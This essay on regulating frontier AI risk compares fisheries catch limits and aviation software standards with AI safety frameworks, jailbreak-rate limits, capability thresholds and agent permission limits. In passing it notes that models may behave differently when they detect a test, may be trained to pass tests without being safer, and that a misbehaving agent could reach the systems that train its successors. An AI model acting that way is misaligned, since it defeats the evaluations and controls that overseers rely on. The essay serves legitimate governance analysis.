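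Near misses, such as the incidents in 2026 in which models entered real organisations' systems, have the advantage of being real events, but they are rare, so the count is noisy. If a regulator normally sees four a year, it will see eight or more about once in twenty years by chance. If it checks every three months, it should expect one near miss each time, but it will see two or more about a quarter of the time. Several near misses may also have a single cause, as eight of the 2026 incidents did. The biggest problem is that companies find more near misses when they look harder. A rule that tightened a developer's limit after each report would penalise the developers that investigate and disclose.

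Capability scores should rise before misuse does, because a model usually needs an ability before anyone can misuse it. They are also easy to track, since Epoch AI already publishes an index. But unlike fish biomass, which can recover, the best AI score almost never falls, so a rule that cut AI use as capability rose would eventually stop all use unless the regulator kept moving the trigger. The scores also don't measure how well safeguards work. They would be more useful for deciding when to require new tests than for setting the limit.

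Safeguard failures found in testing look like the best of the three. They happen often enough to measure, they can become less frequent when a developer improves its protections, and testers can find them before release. In Anthropic's sandbox tests, for example, the failure rate fell sharply from one model to the next. In 1,000 independent runs, a failure rate of 3 percent would have a margin of error of about one percentage point.

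That margin accounts only for random error. A model may behave differently when it detects signs of a test, and a developer may train its model to pass the test without making it safer. The measured failure rate could then stay low while the danger grew, just as the trawlers' catch rates stayed high while the cod disappeared. Independent testers with unpublished tests would help, as research surveys do in fisheries, because the results would not come from the people whose limits depend on them.

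### What such a rule could limit

Suppose testers measure *s*, the percentage of dangerous test cases in which a developer's safeguards fail. If *s* is at most 1 percent, the developer may run its full allowance of autonomous work. Above that, its allowance is

full allowance × 1 / *s*

until *s* reaches 5 percent, when the work has to stop. At 2 percent the developer may do half as much autonomous work, and at 4 percent a quarter. If safeguards fail equally often in tests and in use, the expected number of failures stays the same between 1 and 5 percent, because the amount of work falls as the failure rate rises.

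This would limit safeguard failures, but nobody knows how many failures correspond to a given risk of catastrophe. ICES could set the limit point for mackerel because the stock had been that low before and had still produced plenty of young. Society has no similar record of coming close to an AI catastrophe and recovering, so the levels of 1 and 5 percent would be guesses.

Simulation could at least rule out bad guesses. A developer that starts at half its risk limit could reach the limit in a year or in a month, depending on how fast its risk grows. A rule that requires tests every six months would pass a simulation of slow growth but fail one of fast growth. The regulator could then require monthly tests or a larger starting margin without knowing which growth rate is correct. The rule would still need an exceptional-circumstances clause for developments that no simulation included. For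 AI, the fallback should probably be to stop expanding use until someone has investigated.

A regulator could cut autonomous work by models on a developer's own servers within days, faster than most fisheries can react. It would need that speed because AI use is growing quickly. It has no comparable way to cut the use of published weights, and a cut to biological advice may come after an attacker already has the answer. These two cases resemble that of horse mackerel, where even a complete halt to fishing may not restore the stock within the forecast period.

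Reversibility is the hardest condition to meet. US managers can accept a 40 percent chance of overfishing because a stock will often recover if they reduce the catch later. Suppose a regulator applied the same buffer formula to a limit beyond which an AI catastrophe would follow, and accepted only a 1 in 10,000 chance of exceeding it. The formula's *z* would then be −3.72, and the regulator could allow 26 percent of the estimated limit if *σ* were 0.36, 2.4 percent if it were 1.0, and about 0.06 percent if it were 2.0. The allowed share varies more than 400-fold with a *σ* that nobody can measure for AI, and the calculation relies on the bell curve being accurate for extremely unlikely errors. An adjustable limit therefore suits frequent, repairable harms, such as minor intrusions by AI agents, better than a catastrophe that happens once.

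## Requiring safeguards instead of assigning numbers

A regulator that cannot work out a safe total risk can require safeguards from each developer instead of assigning each one a share of the total. A safeguard requirement obliges a developer to have a stated protective measure, whether or not anyone can measure how much it lowers the risk. The requirements become stricter where a failure would do more harm. Aviation, the standard example of a divided risk target, already regulates its software this way.

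### Levels of rigour for aircraft software

Engineers traditionally found design errors by testing a system exhaustively, and the FAA accepts that this may still work for simple systems. A complex system can have too many states to list or test, so its manufacturer may use development assurance, a planned set of activities that gives adequate confidence that the manufacturer has found and corrected errors in the requirements, design and finished product. The worse the possible effects of a malfunction, the more rigorous these activities must be.

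The guidelines for software are in DO-178. *New Challenges In Certification For Aircraft Software* (Rushby, 2011) describes the 1992 version, DO-178B, which sorts software into five levels. Each level except the lowest has a list of objectives, such as tracing every requirement to the code and the tests.

| Level | Worst effect if the software fails | Objectives | Limit for a failure condition of that severity, per flight hour |
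|---|---|---|---|
| A | Catastrophic | 66 | 1 × 10⁻⁹ |
| B | Hazardous, such as serious injuries to a few people | 65 | 1 × 10⁻⁷ |
| C | Major, such as a significant loss of safety margin | 57 | 1 × 10⁻⁵ |
| D | Minor, such as slightly more work for the crew | 28 | 1 × 10⁻³, which the manufacturer need not demonstrate |
| E | None | 0 | None |

*Explicate '78* (Holloway and Graydon, 2018) sets out the argument implicit in the next version, DO-178C. At Level D, the manufacturer shows that the software's requirements reflect what the aeroplane needs from it, and that the finished code meets them. Level C adds checks on the intermediate steps, the software's architecture and detailed requirements. Levels B and A require people independent of the development team to do more of the checks, and Level A also requires the most demanding tests.

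The limits in the table's last column apply to the failure condition as a whole, and nobody has to show that the software itself fails that rarely. Rushby finds it puzzling that the objectives all concern whether the software is correct, while the limits concern how often something goes wrong. Level A has one more objective than Level B, but its tolerated rate is a hundred times lower.

One answer, which Rushby credits to earlier work by several software researchers, is that the checks support a belief that the program has no faults. Suppose the checks at one level justify 99 percent confidence in this, and those at the next justify 99.9 percent. The chance that the program will ever fail is then at most 1 percent at the first level and 0.1 percent at the second. This explains how more checking could lower the risk, but nobody has established how much confidence each level provides. Rushby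 was blunter about standards of this kind in an earlier talk, *Scientific Certification*, where he saw "no causal or evidential link from processes to goals".

Nevertheless, when Rushby wrote, nobody had attributed a crash in passenger service to a software error. He thinks the standard deserves some of the credit, but he lists advantages that other industries may lack. Investigators study every accident and incident, passenger aircraft are fundamentally similar, big innovations come 10 or 20 years apart, and the few companies involved have long experience.

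This method depends on judging correctly how severe a failure would be. In 2018 and 2019, two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed, killing 346 people, after software on each plane repeatedly pushed the nose down in response to false readings from a single sensor. The software did what its requirements specified, but Boeing had classed an unwanted activation as less than catastrophic, partly because it assumed that pilots would respond quickly. DO-178C offers little protection against such a mistake because, as Holloway and Graydon observe, it relies on a separate safety process and on the system's requirements. A 2020 law directed the FAA to make manufacturers clearly document failure modes and pilots' response times, and the FAA's current guidance follows that instruction.

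### Limiting what one failure can do

The rule that no single failure may be catastrophic is also a safeguard requirement. Designers must add something that contains the failure, such as a backup, a barrier or a monitor. They must also look for obscure ways that the same fault could defeat the containment, such as an intermittent short circuit that stops a monitor from detecting the fault it is meant to catch.

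An AI version could require a developer to assume that its model will comply with a dangerous request, and to show that something else would still prevent a catastrophe. The developer wouldn't have to estimate how often the model complies, but it would have to show that the other safeguard doesn't share the model's weakness, which may be difficult if that safeguard is also an AI model. The rule would also effectively forbid publishing the weights of a model that could help someone build a weapon capable of mass killing. Once the weights are public, the developer's only remaining safeguard is the model's own refusals, which users can train away.

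Aviation's rule for wheel brakes limits the effect of a failure rather than its probability. No single failure in the brake system may more than double the distance the aeroplane needs to stop. The FAA exempts such failures from its general rule on probabilities because the circumstances in which a brake might fail are too varied for anyone to determine how often it would happen or what the outcome would be. A manufacturer can still calculate how far the aeroplane rolls with one part disabled. The exemption covers only the stopping distance. If a broken hydraulic line also affects the spoilers, the wing panels that help to slow the aeroplane on the ground, the general rule applies.

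A similar rule for AI agents could limit what each agent can access. A developer might give each agent its own credentials, valid for one project and a few hours, so that an agent that goes wrong cannot access the systems that train its successors. An inspector could check those permissions without knowing how often agents go wrong. But the rule has to limit something that bounds the harm, as stopping distance does. Restricting network access, for example, does not prevent a model from giving dangerous advice in its answers.

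Other industries use such rules too. Touzet and colleagues found that nuclear power, aviation, cybersecurity, finance and submarine operations all combine deterministic guarantees with probabilistic assessment. A deterministic guarantee rules out an unacceptable event under stated conditions, however unlikely those conditions are. For example, US nuclear regulations require emergency cooling to keep the metal around the fuel below 2,200 degrees Fahrenheit after a specified range of pipe breaks. Probabilistic assessment covers the wider range of things that could go wrong.

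This comparison supports requiring safeguards but not dropping numbers, since none of the five sectors has dropped them entirely. AI developers cannot yet prove that a model will behave safely, so for now the firmest guarantees will probably cover the ordinary software and hardware around the model, such as the agents' permissions.

### Capability thresholds and the safeguards they call for

The nearest equivalents of software levels in frontier AI are the capability thresholds in developers' safety frameworks. Anthropic's current policy has two for chemical and biological weapons.

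| | Known kinds of weapon | Novel weapons |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold | The model significantly helps people with a basic technical background, such as a science degree, to make or obtain and use a weapon that could cause catastrophic damage | The model lets a well-funded team do work that would otherwise need one of perhaps a few hundred leading specialists, on a weapon whose effects could match or exceed those of COVID-19 |
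| Anthropic's plan | Keep or improve its current filters, access controls, security and searches for ways around them | Apply protections at least as strong to more kinds of use, and advise governments on detecting and responding to the threat |
| Recommendation for every developer | Argue strongly that individuals and small teams won't become significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe, by using the model or stealing it | Make the same argument for well-resourced groups, which will probably require much stronger security |

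For known weapons, Anthropic expects to meet its own recommendation continuously, though it does not guarantee this against attackers who keep adapting. It makes no such prediction for novel weapons. There it recommends security at roughly level 4 on a scale from the research organisation RAND, a level meant to stop most ordinary operations by leading state hackers, but its own plan does not mention that level. The recommendation therefore becomes stricter as the danger grows, as in aviation, but the company's commitment to meeting it weakens.

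The EU's Code of Practice covers similar risks in a single category, chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks or accidents. That category includes both lowering the barriers for malicious people, which resembles Anthropic's first threshold, and increasing the damage they could do, which is closer to the second. Developers who sign the code define measurable tiers of risk in terms of capabilities, including at least one tier that the model has not reached. They choose safeguards that hold up under deliberate attack, such as filters and staged access, and state which kinds of thieves their security is meant to stop. If the remaining risk is unacceptable, they have to act, for instance by restricting the model or keeping it off the market.

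Under both documents, the developer decides much of what its duty requires. DO-178B gives a manufacturer 66 objectives for its most critical software, and the manufacturer cannot shorten the list just because it considers its program safe enough. Anthropic once specified controls in advance for future models, but found such lists "overly rigid" and now prefers to specify what a developer should be able to argue.

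### How the published frameworks score

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* measures how much these documents commit developers to. Researchers at SaferAI, a nonprofit that works on AI risk management, assessed the frameworks of twelve companies against 65 criteria drawn from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. They gave each company a score from 0 to 100 percent on each criterion and weighted the criteria by importance. Firm promises scored higher than phrases such as "we may consider". One or two researchers scored each framework, then two others reviewed all the scores for consistency.

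Anthropic came first with 34 percent and OpenAI second with 33 percent. Cohere came last with 8 percent, and the median was 18 percent. The study also calculates what a company would score if it copied the best existing commitment on every criterion.

| Area | Median | Best existing commitments combined |
|---|---|---|
| Identifying risks | 16 percent | 47 percent |
| Analysing and evaluating risks | 17 percent | 39 percent |
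| Safeguards and monitoring | 21 percent | 54 percent |
| Governance | 20 percent | 75 percent |
| Overall | 18 percent | 54 percent |

A typical company could thus triple its score without inventing anything. The gap is largest in governance, where seven of the twelve companies scored zero for involving internal auditors and the median score for having a senior executive in charge of risk was also zero. Both practices are ordinary in banks, and an AI company could adopt them without solving any new scientific problem.

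The results for safeguards matter more here. No company scored above 10 percent for setting a measurable standard that its protections against misuse must meet, such as a limit on how often attackers get past them. None proved that those protections were good enough for its own thresholds. Measures against loss of control scored lowest, with a median of 6 percent, because companies mostly described research they hoped to do.

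The scores have several limitations, most of which the researchers acknowledge. They are based on what companies have written down, so a company with good unpublished practices would score too low, and one that breaks its promises would score too high. xAI, for example, released its Grok 4 model without publishing the evaluation results it had promised. SaferAI also helped write the framework of G42, which came third. The rankings depend on what an assessor counts. Meta scored 21 percent and Google DeepMind 20 percent, but AI Lab Watch, which considered more than the frameworks, gave Meta 5 percent and Google DeepMind 20 percent. The study assessed version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy, which the company has since rewritten.

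Even so, the finding about measurable standards is hard to dismiss, because anyone can check it by looking for a number in the documents. Developers have adopted the general form of aviation's levels, but mostly without a list of tasks detailed enough for an outsider to check that each one was done.

### More developers with the same duties

Giving every developer the same duties does not limit the total risk. Suppose the required safeguards reduce each developer's risk to 5 × 10⁻⁶ per year. Eight developers would create a total risk of 4 × 10⁻⁵, which is within the target of 1 × 10⁻⁴ from the earlier examples. Thirty would create 1.5 × 10⁻⁴, exceeding the target even if they all complied. A regulator could make the duties stricter as the number of developers grows, but without measured rates it would not know how much stricter to make them.

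Duties avoid some of the problems that shares create. A developer gains nothing by splitting one model into five variants, because each variant needs the same safeguards. An established company's obligations do not change when a rival enters the market. Common duties also help with substitution, because attackers gain less by switching models if every company in the market has to block dangerous requests. However, attackers could still use open models and models from outside the regulator's territory.

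There is also no agreed way to decide how much protection is enough. A filter that blocks 90 percent of dangerous requests and one that blocks 99.9 percent could both satisfy a duty to have a filter. The regulator could set a standard for the safeguard itself. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* suggests, as an example, a 1 percent limit on the success rate of jailbreaks, which are prompts that get around a model's restrictions. Testing against such a limit is far easier than measuring the probability of a catastrophe. If 300 independent attempts all fail, a tester can be 95 percent confident that the success rate for attempts of that kind is below 1 percent.

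The FAA's one-in-a-thousand limit on hidden faults is a comparable standard. It applies only to dangerous faults that the manufacturer could not practically eliminate, and engineers can check it against maintenance intervals and service records.

The 1 percent limit would be less reliable than the FAA's figure because attackers, unlike equipment faults, adapt to safeguards. If someone publishes a jailbreak that always works, the success rate for anyone who uses it will be 100 percent, whatever an earlier test found. The regulator would need to repeat the test with new attacks and set developers a deadline for fixing the weaknesses it reveals. Even then, nobody would know how much a lower jailbreak rate reduces the chance of a catastrophe.

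### Passing the test without being safe

A company may meet a requirement and miss its purpose. Rushby's example is a Level A test method that measures how thoroughly tests exercise the branches in a program. Engineers must derive the tests from the written requirements, which has two benefits besides thorough testing. The requirements have to be nearly as detailed as the code, and the tests can reveal code that no requirement would activate. A manufacturer could propose another method that tests the code just as thoroughly but lacks both of these benefits. The regulator might not notice, because DO-178B does not explain the purpose of most of its objectives.

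Rushby recommends that a standard state the purpose of each objective and, ideally, the full argument for why the objectives make the product safe. An AI rule could do the same with little extra effort. If it required a filter on dangerous biological requests, it could add that the purpose is to stop anyone with access from getting help with them. A company could not then leave its contractors' conversations unfiltered on the grounds that contractors are not customers.

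The alternative to a fixed list is a safety case, in which the company argues, with evidence, that its particular system is safe. Anthropic's move from lists of controls to "strong arguments" is a step in this direction. Safety cases can fit an unusual system better and avoid useless work, but they depend heavily on whoever judges them. Rushby cites the 2006 crash of a British Nimrod military aircraft, whose safety case an independent review later found to have been worthless.

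Anthropic acknowledges that one developer's idea of a good risk assessment may be very different from another's, and thinks that third parties should ideally decide which arguments are adequate. Under its own policy, however, the final decision belongs to the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of the policy. Fixed requirements are therefore better for safeguards that people already understand, such as access controls and security. For loss of control, where developers do not yet know which measures work, a list of requirements would mostly consist of guesses, and an argument judged by independent experts is probably the best option.

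### Thresholds as a stand-in for risk

Capability thresholds are also an imperfect guide to when safeguards are necessary. Touzet and colleagues argue that a capability is a source of risk, not the risk itself, so a test score should be an input to a risk estimate. The score leaves out who wants to attack, whom they would target and what else they would need. Two models with the same score can pose very different risks if one is available to a hundred vetted laboratories and the other to anyone.

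Developers have also had trouble deciding where to set the thresholds. An early version of Anthropic's policy called for stronger safeguards once a model could copy itself and survive without human help. The company later decided that the level of this ability it had first chosen did not justify stronger safeguards, and made the threshold a trigger for further testing instead. It has revised its threshold for automated AI research twice since April 2026 and admits that the threshold is difficult to define in practice. It also changed its threshold for novel weapons in May.

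Some revision is useful, because a misplaced threshold either wastes effort or triggers safeguards too late. But the pace of revision makes it hard to learn from experience. DO-178 went through four versions in about thirty years, and aircraft flew for decades under some of them. Anthropic published nine versions of its policy between September 2023 and July 2026. No version lasted long enough for anyone to judge whether its safeguards were adequate from whether catastrophes occurred.

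A threshold still has a practical advantage over a risk estimate. If testers cannot rule out that a model has reached the threshold, the developer can apply the safeguards anyway. If they prove unnecessary, the developer will have spent extra money and blocked some harmless requests. It is less clear what a developer should do when it is unsure whether it is within its share of a total risk target.

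### Which premises remain

Requiring safeguards removes the need for two of the six premises behind dividing a target, because nobody has to measure the rate at which a developer causes catastrophes or add the rates together. Independence still matters wherever a rule relies on two safeguards, but the developer has to establish it only for its own system, not for every combination of companies.

Requiring safeguards also makes the unit and its stability easier to handle. A regulator doesn't need to know how many models or developers there are, although it still has to define whom the rule covers. A developer still has to retest a model after changes that could make an old result wrong, but it doesn't have to renegotiate a share of the risk target.

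The regulator still needs a list of what to guard against. A threshold for biological weapons exists only because someone thought of biological weapons, and no company in the SaferAI study scored above 10 percent for looking for new kinds of risk. Limits on what an agent can reach depend less on the list, since they contain some failures that nobody predicted. And because the regulator doesn't calculate a total risk, gaps in the list can't make that total wrong.

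Someone must also have the authority to require the safeguards and check them. In the same study, only OpenAI and G42 scored at least 25 percent for having outsiders verify their protections against misuse, and both left this verification to their own discretion. California can fine a large developer up to $1 million for each violation of its own framework, but it is unclear what counts as a violation, especially when the framework is vague. The EU could use its stronger powers over models on its market to enforce specific safeguards without first agreeing on a total risk target.
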